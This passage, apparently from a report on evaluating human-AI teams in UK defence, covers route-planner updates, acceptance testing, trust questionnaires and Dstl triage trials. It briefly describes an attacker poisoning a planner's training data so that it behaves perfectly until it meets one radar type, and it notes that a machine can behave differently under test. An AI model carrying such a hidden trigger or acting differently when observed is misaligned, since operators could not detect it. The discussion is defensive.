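
Some studies of shared awareness look at communication. According to the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), team awareness improved when members of mixed teams volunteered information, but it developed more slowly than in all-human teams because the software's language was limited. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether partners can establish mutual understanding. Its 40 participants worked with an AI as either helper or worker. In half of the sessions, the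 helper could see the work area and so had evidence of whether the worker had understood. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

Other researchers want the machine to estimate what the person knows. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) is about robots that do this by observing people, without pausing the task or putting sensors on anyone. In earlier work with a simulated kitchen, the same team tried to predict how people would answer questions about the situation. A replanning aid with this ability could infer that the operator had probably not seen a new radar and point it out. Its estimates would also be forecasts, so an experimenter could score them with the same formula used for the operator's forecasts.

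Agreement is the simplest measure of shared awareness, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the operator and the aid give the same answers to ten questions about the mission. If the operator learned everything from the aid's map, this shows only that the operator read the map. If the map puts a radar eight kilometres from its true position, both will give the same wrong answer. Experimenters should therefore compare both sets of answers with the simulator's records as well as with each other. They should also include questions about what the aid will do, because the operator and version D could agree on the position of every aircraft and radar while the operator is wrong about the next turn.

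## Interface design and acceptance testing

An operator cannot be aware of information that the control station never shows, or that it shows only on a page operators don't open when they are short of time. Designers therefore determine much of the operator's awareness long before the first mission. In JSP 912, the UK Ministry of Defence divides human factors integration (HFI) into six stages: user need definition, system requirements definition, tender assessment, detailed system design, test and acceptance, and in-service feedback. A project to buy the ground station and its replanning aid would go through all six.

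### From a need to a list of risks

In the first stage, the front-line command works out what it needs. Someone there acts as the HFI focus and studies earlier equipment, using accident and near-miss databases and feedback from units. The study also covers good features, because operators who already know a map's symbols need less training. The command then drafts user requirements, such as "operators shall be able to keep three aircraft clear of known radars while searching", and describes who the operators will be.

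The second stage includes early human factors analysis, the only analysis that every programme must carry out. It is often a workshop in which users, trainers and engineers look for problems in each of the five HFI domains, then judge how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. They record the results in a register. One entry for the ground station might be "operators may approve a poor route because they have no time to check it". It would have high priority, the supplier's HFI manager would own it, and the response would be a simulator trial with deliberately flawed routes.

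Most of the later spending on HFI follows from this analysis, so a risk that nobody raises may never be tested in a trial. A workshop that considers only the planner as delivered could easily miss the risk that it will behave differently a month after delivery.

### Task analysis and predicted errors

Task analysis breaks a job into steps and identifies what a person needs for each. Analysts can then predict errors by asking how each step might fail. SHERPA, an established method that David Embrey published in 1986, gives them a checklist of error types, such as acting too late, acting on the wrong object or leaving out a check. They also note each error's consequences and whether the operator could still recover. The table applies this approach to a new radar.

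| Step | What the operator needs | Error to expect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the radar | A symbol and an alert | Misses the alert during a radio call | Repeat the alert until the operator answers |
| Find the aircraft at risk | Positions and headings of all three | Picks the wrong aircraft | Draw each route in its aircraft's colour |
| Check the proposed route | Distance from radars, fuel, area left unsearched | Checks the distance but not the fuel | Show the expected fuel beside the route |
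| Tell the ground commander | The new arrival time | Gives the old time | Put the new time on the same screen |

Human reliability analysis assigns probabilities to errors. If the planner proposes an unsafe route in 1 of every 100 replannings, and operators approve one in ten of those routes, an aircraft will fly an unsafe route once in every 1,000 replannings on average. In a squadron that replans 200 times a month, that is about once every five months.

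The operators' error rate depends on the planner as well as the operators. If retraining halves the unsafe proposals, but the remaining ones look so ordinary that operators approve three in ten, the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000. An analyst who updated only the planner's figure would predict a fall to 0.5.

### What a supplier must show

Project teams use Defence Standard 00-251 as the basis for contracting suppliers' HFI work, according to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 1* (2021), an earlier version of the policy's directive half. The standard's generic requirements cover what people must be able to do (user requirements), the characteristics the solution needs for that (system requirements), and the HFI work the supplier must carry out (process requirements).

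The system requirements have to suit everything from a radio to a warship, so the project team must make them specific before anyone can test them. For each requirement, the team agrees an owner, a priority, a way to demonstrate compliance, and both a threshold and a more ambitious objective for performance. For the ground station, the threshold might be that 90 per cent of trained operators identify the aircraft at risk within ten seconds of an alert, and the objective might be 95 per cent within five.

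In the third stage, bidders submit an HFI plan and state whether they comply with each requirement. The project team can ask Dstl or another specialist to check whether the design could achieve what a bidder claims. In the fourth stage, the winning supplier develops the design and provides prototypes for representative users to try. The Ministry approves the supplier's detailed HFI plan, but its approval does not commit it to accepting the product.

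During test and acceptance, the supplier usually runs the tests. The Ministry's HFI focus checks beforehand that the tests will produce the right evidence, then observes them and reviews the reports. The supplier links the evidence for each requirement to an entry in a matrix. If the station misses a threshold, the supplier has to quantify and justify the shortfall, and the Ministry may trade it against other requirements. Testing becomes more realistic as the project matures, moving from parts of the system in a laboratory to a prototype in a detailed simulation and then to a pre-production system on a representative platform.

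A test can be weak evidence even if every operator passes. If exactly 90 per cent of all operators could meet the ten-second limit, the chance that all 20 in a random sample would do so is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the supplier needs 29 operators, all of whom pass. It could manage a test of that size once, but would struggle to repeat it before every update.

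### Usability, transparency and explanation

ISO 9241-11 defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals in a particular context. An interface is transparent if it shows what the machine is doing and why. The replanning aid's interface could show which aircraft are being replanned, which radars have been taken into account and the predicted fuel use. An explanation answers a question about a particular decision. If the operator asks why the aid chose the northern route, the aid might show that the southern route would leave only 12 per cent of the fuel.

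A large "approve" button beside an unlabelled line on a map is usable but not transparent. A screen that lists every number the planner used is transparent, but nobody can read it in twenty seconds. An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. Version A can display its rule, but for version C the engineers may have to add a second program that estimates the planner's reasons. If that program gives fuel as the reason for a northern route, they can test the explanation by giving the simulated aircraft more fuel. If the planner still goes north, fuel was at most part of the reason.

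The Ministry of Defence's main policy for AI projects, *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence Part 1* (2024), acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a trained system in human terms. The policy puts more weight on performance, and therefore on testing. This is reasonable for version C. For version D, the trial has to make up for the missing explanation, but each update makes the trial less informative.

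More transparency does not reliably improve decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more informative interface in 2026 and found that it did not make people's checks meaningfully more accurate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues report experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its output, but showing people the model's workings made them worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

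Explanations can also lead people to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

None of these experiments tested military operators who had worked with the same planner for months, and such operators might make better use of the extra information. But the results are a good reason not to accept a display just because operators like it. The supplier should test operators with and without the display on a mix of sound and flawed routes, and count both the flawed routes they approve and the sound ones they reject.

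### The assumption behind acceptance

A successful trial is good evidence about later missions only if the design that passed is the one operators will use. JSP 912 protects this condition by having the project progressively freeze the design during testing. Engineers keep the design under version control, and any change must go through a formal process that includes assessing its effects on people. This works well for versions A and B, whose rules stay the same until a programmer edits them.

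Version C also stays the same, but its trial may not cover the conditions it meets later. If the supplier tested it over flat ground and the squadron then deployed to mountains, nobody would know what routes it would choose there. Version A would be untested in mountains too, but its operators would at least know that it still kept 15 kilometres from every known radar. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed an AI system its operational design domain. Under JSP 936, project teams must define the domain in which the system has performed acceptably and monitor whether it is still operating there. Acceptance of version C can therefore last as long as the squadron stays within that domain and the operators' training stays current.

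Version D can violate the assumption while staying within the domain. After an update, the screen and buttons look the same, so an inspector who compares the interface with its specification will find no change. But the interface may no longer suit the planner. If the old planner made two or three turns per route, the supplier may have designed a map that shows up to four clearly. An updated planner that makes nine turns could produce a tangle of overlapping lines. The usability results and the times in the task analysis would then apply only to the old planner.

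### When a better planner makes a worse team

Even if the routes remain easy to read, an update can put errors where operators have stopped looking for them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced this as the problem of compatibility. They showed that an update could make an AI more accurate but reduce the joint performance of the person and AI, because people had learned when to rely on the old version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

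Their basic measure compares the two versions case by case:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the ground station handles 1,000 replannings, 600 on the coast and 400 in mountains. The old planner rarely makes a mistake on the coast, so operators approve its routes there at a glance. It often makes mistakes in mountains, so they check every mountain route, catch nine out of ten flawed ones and replace those with safe routes. The table compares two possible updates to the planner, assuming that operators keep these habits.

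| Planner | Flawed routes on the coast | Flawed routes in mountains | Total flawed | Flawed routes flown | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 80 | 86 | 6 + 8 = 14 | |
| First update | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 + 2 = 32 | 96.7% |
| Second update | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 100% |

Both updates raise the planner's accuracy from 91.4 to 95 per cent. But aircraft fly more than twice as many flawed routes as before with the first update, and about a third as many with the second. The compatibility scores are based on the assumption that the first update's 30 coastal errors are all new, and that every mountain error under either update was already an error in the old version. Of the 914 situations the old planner got right, the first update therefore also gets 884 right.

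A score of 96.7 per cent sounds reassuring, which is a weakness of the basic measure. It counts all new errors equally, but a new error on the coast almost always leads to a flawed flight, while one in the mountains does so only a tenth of the time. An evaluator can allow for this by multiplying the number of flawed routes in each kind of situation, *e*<sub>i</sub>, by the fraction of them that operators approve, *a*<sub>i</sub>:

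flawed routes flown = Σ *e*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>

Operators could also change their habits. If someone warned them about the coast and they checked every route there as carefully as in the mountains, only 5 flawed routes would get through under the first update. At 30 seconds per check, the extra checks would take five hours per 1,000 replannings.

Bansal and colleagues proposed changing the training instead, by adding a penalty for errors in cases the old version got right. Developers can increase the penalty to get a more compatible update, though this may reduce accuracy. The penalty is easiest to apply in classification, where each answer is right or wrong. For a route planner, north and south may both be safe, so an update that switches between them can score 100 per cent and still surprise operators. Evaluators of version D should therefore also count how often an update changes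 a sound route in a way operators would notice.

### What the Ministry asks of AI projects

JSP 936, which the Ministry issued in November 2024, deals with updates more directly than JSP 912, the HFI policy. Under JSP 936, users must take part in testing, including after developers retrain a system. Project teams must also analyse the division of work between people and AI in every mode, and make sure that people remain accountable for the system's effects. Military projects must still follow JSP 912, although the Ministry notes in a footnote that neither JSP 912 nor Defence Standard 00-251 specifically addresses AI.

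When new training data changes an AI system, the team must test old behaviours as well as new ones. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one ability while learning another. Such tests could reveal the first update's errors on the coast if the team compares results for each kind of situation. If the team compared only totals, the update would look better, because its planner makes 50 errors instead of 86.

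Other parts of the policy could encourage teams to compare total errors. The Ministry of Defence suggests that teams may be able to justify an AI system by arguing that it is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces, and uses route planning as an example. It also mentions the principle of "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance. The first update passes if a team takes "globally" to mean the planner's total errors, but fails if the team counts the flawed routes that aircraft fly.

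The Ministry wants training to teach users how a system behaves, where its limits are and how far to trust it in different conditions. It also wants them to practise unusual situations, including ones where they must return to older ways of working. This is good advice for any of the four versions, but the training section has no rule for when an update requires refresher training.

The policy requires monitoring of both the AI's performance and its environment at an "appropriate" rate. Leaving the rate open makes sense in a policy that covers office software as well as weapons, but it means each project has to decide how quickly it needs to discover a bad update. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

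The Ministry describes much of JSP 936 as an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It planned a second part with detailed guidance. *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool created with Dstl, describes that part as unavailable to the public. The Defence AI Centre has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. In *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker describes the handbook's approach to assurance as a cycle of review rather than a single check before use. Developers also have to consider human needs and limitations throughout a system's life.

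The handbook includes templates for model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Developers keep these cards up to date. System cards cover the wider system and its environment. As Whittaker points out, a model card alone does not describe the risks fully enough. For the first update, the model card could correctly report 95 per cent accuracy, while the system card warned that operators seldom check routes on the coast. The operators would still need that warning in a form they could read before take-off.

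These requirements may change. The Ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 (Ministry of Defence, *Laying the Groundwork*, 2025), and the panel had an update to the responsible AI policy on its agenda in December 2025 (Ministry of Defence, *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025).

### Accepting the planner again

The HFI process already provides for re-acceptance. After a significant modification, JSP 912 requires the project to repeat the earlier procedures on a suitable scale, possibly including the full cycle from requirements to acceptance. The guidance sets no threshold for "significant". Under the guidance, the team supporting a system in service may have to bring in an HFI specialist to assess a change. No team could repeat the full process for software that soldiers can adapt within 24 hours, as they can with the ANVIL drone kit.

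A staged version is more realistic. Engineers would first run the old and new planners overnight through the same recorded situations and estimate how many more flawed routes operators would approve. A few operators would then work through the situations where the routes had changed most, without knowing which routes were flawed. If the result of either step exceeded an agreed limit, the squadron would keep the old planner until after a larger trial. In the example, the overnight run should find the 30 new coastal errors, and the operators' session should show whether operators still approve them at a glance.

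This would catch many bad updates, but the recorded situations come from flights that the old planner directed. If the new planner takes aircraft down valleys the old one avoided, the recordings will contain few examples of flight there. Engineers can simulate such flights, but the test then depends on the simulation's accuracy. Operators who take part in every session may also become better at spotting flawed routes than the rest of the squadron, so the experimenters should regularly bring in new operators. Trials with several differently trained planners could show in advance how much operators' performance varies between planners.

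The contract has to allow for all this. The Ministry advises teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, and to settle who owns the tests. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief from the American think tank CSIS, argues that faster procurement does not necessarily deal with AI's unique characteristics, and recommends redesigning contracts to fit how the technology works. For version D, the Ministry would need to buy repeated tests along with the updates. Otherwise, each test could require a new negotiation, and the squadron would be under pressure to skip the test.

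In-service feedback, the sixth stage, covers problems that the tests missed. The in-service team keeps the risk register open, collects reports from operators, maintainers and trainers, and shares lessons through a defence-wide database. It also looks for differences between the written procedure and what people do. For the ground station, this could reveal that operators no longer check coastal routes, which engineers need to know before they judge an update.

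Feedback takes much longer to reveal a bad update. Suppose the squadron replans 100 times a week. The old planner leads to an average of 1.4 flawed flights a week, and the first update raises this to 3.2. If the team investigates whenever it sees four or more in a week, it will raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of weeks with the old planner. With the updated planner, it has only about a 40 per cent chance of noticing the problem in the first week. Even that assumes someone recognises and reports every flawed route, including those on which nothing bad happened. With weekly updates, the planner responsible may have been replaced before the team has enough reports to identify it.

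Longer intervals between updates would give the team more time to collect evidence and operators more time to learn how the planner behaves. However, the squadron would wait longer for a planner that could handle a new type of radar. An urgent update may be worth using after only the overnight run, but operators should know that it has not passed the other tests. The squadron could require operators to check every route until it has.

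## Trust and trustworthiness

An operator who approves a route without checking it is relying on the planner, perhaps because they trust it, or perhaps because they have twenty seconds left and no better plan. Another operator may think highly of the planner and still draw routes by hand to stay in practice. An experimenter can observe reliance, which is behaviour, but has to ask about or infer trust, which is an attitude. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool developed with Dstl for defence AI projects, gives a common definition of trust as a psychological state that includes "the intention to accept vulnerability" because one expects well of the other party. For an operator approving a route, the vulnerability is that an aircraft may be lost if the planner is wrong.

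A machine's trustworthiness is how far it merits trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. The American defence research agency DARPA (2024) has described its goal as AI that people would be willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so".

### Why high trust can be a bad result

Suppose the planner proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. The table compares three operators.

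| Operator | Sound routes accepted | Sound routes rejected | Flawed routes accepted | Flawed routes rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 88 |
| Approves 80 routes at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

The operator who approves everything would probably report the most trust, but lets through five times as many flawed routes as the one who checks. The operator who approves at random has an acceptance rate equal to the planner's accuracy, 80 per cent, but makes the fewest right decisions. Operators therefore need to trust the planner more in the cases where it is right, as well as trusting it the right amount on average. They can do this only if something on the screen or in their own knowledge helps them tell sound routes from flawed ones.

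Acceptance can also overstate reliance, because an operator may approve a route they would have chosen anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, deals with this by recording decisions before and after advice. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received an accurate or inaccurate recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, given with high or low confidence. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one shows too much reliance on the advice, while keeping a wrong answer despite good advice shows too little. Testing the replanning aid this way would require operators to draw their own route before seeing the planner's, which is practical in a simulator but removes the time pressure that makes people accept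 routes unchecked.

An update can make an operator's trust poorly calibrated without changing it. Suppose an operator of version D has seen 200 routes, 90 per cent of them sound, and an update then lowers the planner's accuracy to 60 per cent. If the operator judges the planner by its whole record, their estimate will still be 87 per cent 20 routes after the update, and will fall to 75 per cent only after 200. People often give recent failures more weight than this, but they first have to recognise them as failures. A questionnaire that gave the same trust score before and after the update would look statistically reliable, even though the operator's trust should have fallen.

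### The standard questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, asked one group to rate how strongly each word related to those ideas, and asked another to judge how similar pairs of words were. They then grouped the answers statistically to produce twelve statements about a system, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

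Five of the twelve statements are unfavourable. They concern whether the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhand way, has suspect intentions or will do harm, and whether the person is wary of it. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. To get a single score, researchers commonly subtract each unfavourable rating from 8, then average all twelve ratings.

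For example, an operator new to the replanning aid might rate the unfavourable statements 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, which are reversed to 7, 7, 6, 5 and 6. If the ratings for the favourable statements are 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 2, the total is 61 and the average is 5.1. The final 2 is for familiarity. A month later it might be 6, which would raise the average to 5.4 even if the operator's opinion of the planner had not changed. Familiarity is an especially poor guide to version D, because after an update the operator may truthfully report familiarity with the aid but know nothing about how the new planner behaves.

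Another criticism is that some of the words suit people better than machines. Few operators would call a route planner underhand, so most will answer 1, which counts as 7 after reversal. Without the statements about deception and underhand behaviour, the new operator's average would be 4.7 instead of 5.1. With trained systems, the question makes more sense than it did in 2000, because a machine can behave differently under test, but an operator is badly placed to notice that.

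Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Some later researchers have treated them as separate. One reason to do so is that an operator who is confident in the replanning aid on the coast but wary of it in mountains could give middling answers throughout and score about 4, the same as someone with no opinion. The unfavourable statements also all come first, which may affect the answers that follow, but experimenters can shuffle the order.

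The most serious limitation is that no score on the scale corresponds to a given level of accuracy. If a planner is right 80 per cent of the time, there is no way to tell whether a score of 5.1 is too high or too low. Scores that rose and fell with the planner's accuracy would be good evidence of validity, but they would not show whether a particular operator trusts it too much. A question with a factual answer would help, such as how many of the planner's next 100 mountain routes will be sound. An operator who says 95 when the true figure is 80 is overconfident by 15 routes. After an update, the experimenter can ask again and see whether the estimate has moved in the right direction.

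### Dstl's seven properties

Dstl's scientists have used a different kind of scale in synthetic environment trials, in which military operators carry out simulated missions. The scale covers seven dimensions of the machine's trustworthiness. For each dimension, the table gives a question about the replanning aid, based on the ordinary engineering sense of the dimension's name, and an example of what an operator could notice during a trial.

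| Dimension | Question about the aid | What an operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does it keep producing sound routes? | Flawed routes, if they recognise them |
| Dependability | Can the crew count on it when it matters? | How it copes with the emergencies in the script |
| Predictability | Does it act as planned? | Departures from the plan |
| Availability | Is it working when the crew needs it? | Crashes and delays |
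| Resilience | Does it recover from faults? | Recovery from any faults that the experimenter stages |
| Safety | Does it avoid harming people and equipment? | Accidents and near misses, if there are any |
| Security | Can an outsider tamper with it? | Almost nothing |

Separate dimensions are more useful than a single trust score, because engineers can act on low availability, whereas a low trust score could have many causes. But the dimensions overlap. Engineers often use "dependability" as a general term for properties that include reliability, availability and safety, so an average of all seven dimensions would count some properties more than once.

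The value of the ratings depends on who gives them. Operators can judge crashes and delays well but safety poorly, because an accident that happens once in 1,000 missions has a 98 per cent chance of not happening in a trial of 20 missions. They have hardly any evidence about security. An attacker who had slipped false recordings into version D's training data, so that it flew too close to one type of radar, would want it to behave perfectly until it met that radar. An operator's high rating for security can mean only that they noticed nothing wrong, which they would also report after a successful attack.

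Such ratings measure how trustworthy the machine seems to the rater, so they are closer to measures of trust than the scale's name suggests. They are still useful, because an operator who thinks the aid is insecure may refuse to use it even if it is secure, and a large gap between a rating and the engineers' evidence shows that operators need better information. The engineers' evidence has to come from other sources. Dstl's *Assurance of AI and autonomous systems*, a short guide for the laboratory's partners, covers how to judge how much confidence to place in a system's safety and trustworthiness and how to communicate the findings. *Principles into Practice* calls for tests at failure points, in unusual cases and in degraded conditions, and for teams to consider the worst that could happen if the system fails.

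One practical change would be to divide the scale among groups of raters. Operators could rate availability and predictability, maintainers could rate resilience, and security specialists who had tried to break into the aid could rate security. Everyone should be able to answer "don't know". If 14 out of 20 operators gave that answer for security, that would be more useful than an average score of 5.6.

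### Surprising actions and unreliable ones

Dstl's scale defines predictability as acting as planned, which suits equipment whose best behaviour the designers can specify in advance. The definition suits version A, but it needs to specify whether "planned" refers to the route agreed before take-off, the rules agreed with the designers or what the operator expects. For example, when a radar comes on and version A turns an aircraft away from it, the aircraft departs from the mission plan, but the operator knows the 15-kilometre rule and expects the turn.

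For a trained planner the choice matters more, because the squadron may have bought it to find routes that nobody had thought of. Suppose version C keeps to the mission plan on 70 of 100 simulated missions and departs from it on 30. The experimenter then reruns every mission with the aircraft held to the plan. On 24 of the 30 departures, version C succeeds where the plan fails, and on the other 6 it fails where the plan succeeds. It also succeeds on 65 of the 70 missions on which it keeps to the plan. Version C therefore acts as planned on 70 per cent of missions and succeeds on 89 per cent. A planner that never departed from the plan would be 100 per cent predictable by Dstl's definition, but would succeed on only 71 per cent.

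An evaluator cannot use a low predictability rating to tell the 24 useful departures from the 6 harmful ones, or to identify the 5 missions that failed because version C stuck to a bad plan. The evaluator needs separate records of whether the planner departed from the plan, whether the operator expected it to, and whether the result was good. The operator's forecasts, scored as in the chapter on situation awareness, can show what the operator expected, and the reruns can show whether the result was good.

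Surprising routes are still a problem, because other units may be relying on what the operator told them about the route. The problem is smaller if the planner shows its new route early enough for the operator to pass on the change, so evaluators could record how much notice operators get. A squadron might accept surprising routes over open sea but require the planner to keep to the expected route wherever other aircraft are flying.

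A machine that learns may behave consistently over minutes but not over weeks. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* defines repeatability in terms of repeated measurements within a short time. Version D could pass a repeatability test on Tuesday and again on Thursday, and still choose different routes on the two days. Any rating of its predictability should therefore include the version number of the software the operator used.

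*Principles into Practice* also draws on Heather Roff and David Danks, who distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding the other's values and priorities. A soldier may trust a colleague in a situation new to both, without knowing what the colleague will do, because the soldier knows what the colleague cares about. If people could trust machines in this way, predictability would matter less. An experiment with military medics tested something close to this kind of trust.

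### The triage trial of October 2025

DARPA's *In the Moment* describes a research programme on decisions like triage (sorting casualties to decide who gets treatment first), where experts disagree and information is ambiguous. The researchers want to know whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that is aligned with them, meaning that it shares their priorities.

Dstl joined this work with trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, a website on the history of British airborne forces, names 16 Medical Regiment as a participant. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from March 2026, the scientists first measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated incidents with many casualties. They looked at four attributes:

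- merit, such as whether the medic would treat a victim before the injured attacker
- the quality of life a casualty could expect afterwards
- the quantity of life
- affiliation, such as whether the medic would favour someone from a similar military background with comparable injuries

An AI then produced the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or differed from the participant's. Participants reviewed these decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

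The announcement doesn't give results or the number of participants. Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that analysis was still going on, and Dstl appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. The trial is therefore evidence of how Dstl now studies trust, but not yet of whether British medics delegate more readily to an aligned AI.

The American side of the programme has published results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). In the study, 64 American military medical staff rated their trust in several decision-makers, including an AI aligned with them, a misaligned one and an unadjusted baseline. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices matched their own more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation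 in ratings. The effect was much clearer when participants had to choose between decision-makers, with the aligned AI preferred to the baseline 85 per cent of the time.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a pilot study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, in which 263 civilians with no medical training judged an AI's triage decisions. When the AI had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on triage and similar decisions, also links alignment to both trust and delegation. The relationship seems real, at least in simulations, though its strength depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

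### What a choice to delegate adds

The way people use rating scales probably explains part of the gap between a correlation of 0.22 and a preference of 85 per cent. One medic may give everybody a 6 and another a 3, which adds variation that has nothing to do with the AI. Asking medics to choose between two decision-makers removes that variation. Choosing also makes them weigh up what they would give up, whereas on a questionnaire they can rate an AI as reliable, honest and dependable and still want to make the decisions themselves.

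Hiding the AI's identity also keeps evaluators' opinions of AI from affecting their choices. In the design that DARPA's Matt Turek described to Defence Connect, triage professionals would compare the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human without knowing which was which. Opinions of AI can be strong, and some favour humans while others favour AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to an AI because it seemed to have no interests of its own.

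Medics in service would know that they were dealing with an AI, so a blinded trial is a good way to test whether alignment affects trust but doesn't reliably predict how many medics would delegate. Dstl could have learned about both by asking participants to choose again after telling them that they were dealing with an AI, but the announcement does not mention a second choice. Forced choices also make delegation hard to predict, because someone who picks the aligned AI over the baseline may prefer to delegate to neither.

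### Whether the decisions were good

Delegation also does not measure the quality of the decisions. Dstl chose scenarios without a correct answer, so a score for accuracy would make no sense. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a paper on a triage dataset, labels the answers to each scenario as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. The "correct" answer is the one that fits the target the AI has been set. An AI can therefore get a perfect score by matching the choices of a reckless medic.

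Real incidents mix open questions with clear-cut ones. Whether to treat the attacker or the victim first may be a matter of values when their injuries are alike, but treating a sprained wrist before a severed artery is a mistake. Suppose a medic makes the right choice in 90 of 100 clear-cut cases with two options each. An AI that copies the medic exactly will agree with the medic in all 100 cases and be right in 90. A better AI that is right in 95 cases, with errors unrelated to the medic's, will agree with the medic in only about 86. If the medic delegates to whichever AI agrees with them more, they will choose the worse one, and nobody will catch the ten mistakes that it and the medic both make.

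McVay and colleagues present alignment as something to add to competence, which is reasonable if someone has already tested competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats the two together, arguing that a rational person should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). An AI with slightly different priorities could be the better choice if it judges injuries more accurately, while one with identical priorities could be the worse choice if, for example, it can rank the casualties on its list but cannot send anyone to look for more. The paper concludes that trusting an agent with every possible problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in what the agent knows.

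Other triage experiments have measured more than willingness to delegate. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Lee counted both how many participants delegated and how many ended with the optimal solution. Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had people play a physician during a pandemic and proposed separate measures of subjective, normative and moral control over the team's decisions. A British follow-up could mix clear-cut cases into the scenarios, have experienced clinicians mark those cases, and report the marks beside the delegation rate.

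Observing what people do after they delegate would also be worthwhile. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, triage experts worked with an agent that divided patients between itself and the expert, based on a questionnaire about the expert's values. All the experts trusted the agent's decisions about its own patients. Two found that its explanations took too long to review, and left those patients with the agent without reading the explanations. Their trust may have been justified, but they had stopped collecting the evidence they would have needed to notice if that changed.

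This matters if developers replace the underlying language model. McVay and colleagues found that, for several language models including Mistral and DeepSeek, aligned versions matched their targets better than baseline versions did. A medic's profile might well carry over to a new model, then, but two models can match the same profile equally well on average and still disagree about a particular casualty. As with the route planner, developers could run both versions through the same scenarios, then show the medic the cases where the decision changed.

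## From decision aid to team member

Dstl's medics reviewed an AI's decisions after it had made them, whereas the operator of a ground station and the replanning aid work on the same mission at the same time, and each depends on what the other does next. Measures of workload, awareness and trust describe only the operator. An operator could score well on all of them and still lose an aircraft because the aid displayed its proposal during a radio call and withdrew it before the call ended. Evaluators have to study the person and the machine together to find failures like that.

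A decision aid answers a question that someone else has chosen. A team member also keeps track of what the others are doing and changes its work to help them. Since at least 1990, British defence scientists have been considering whether a machine could do this.

### The human-electronic crew

In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that engineers treat a person and a computer as a "joint cognitive system" and study how well the pair performs, instead of studying each alone. Aviation researchers expressed the same idea in terms of a two-seat fighter, which has a pilot and a navigator, and asked whether a computer could be the second member of the crew.

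A series of international workshops took up this question. *The Human-Electronic Crew: Is the Team Maturing?* (Emerson, Reinecke and colleagues, 1992) contains the papers from a workshop held in September 1990. *The Human-Electronic Crew: Can We Trust the Team?* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains the proceedings of the third workshop, held in Cambridge in September 1994. John Reising worked at a US Air Force laboratory. Robert Taylor, who had devised the SART awareness scale, helped to edit both volumes. By the second volume he was at the Centre for Human Sciences in Farnborough, then part of the Defence Research Agency, a forerunner of DERA.

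NATO then took up the theme. Its Human Factors and Medicine Panel held a symposium in Edinburgh in April 1998, which produced *Collaborative Crew Performance in Complex Operational Systems* (1998). Four years later, Taylor and two co-authors presented the Cognitive Cockpit at another NATO symposium. Their paper turned the idea of a crew into a design, with a shared task model and contracts about who had authority over what.

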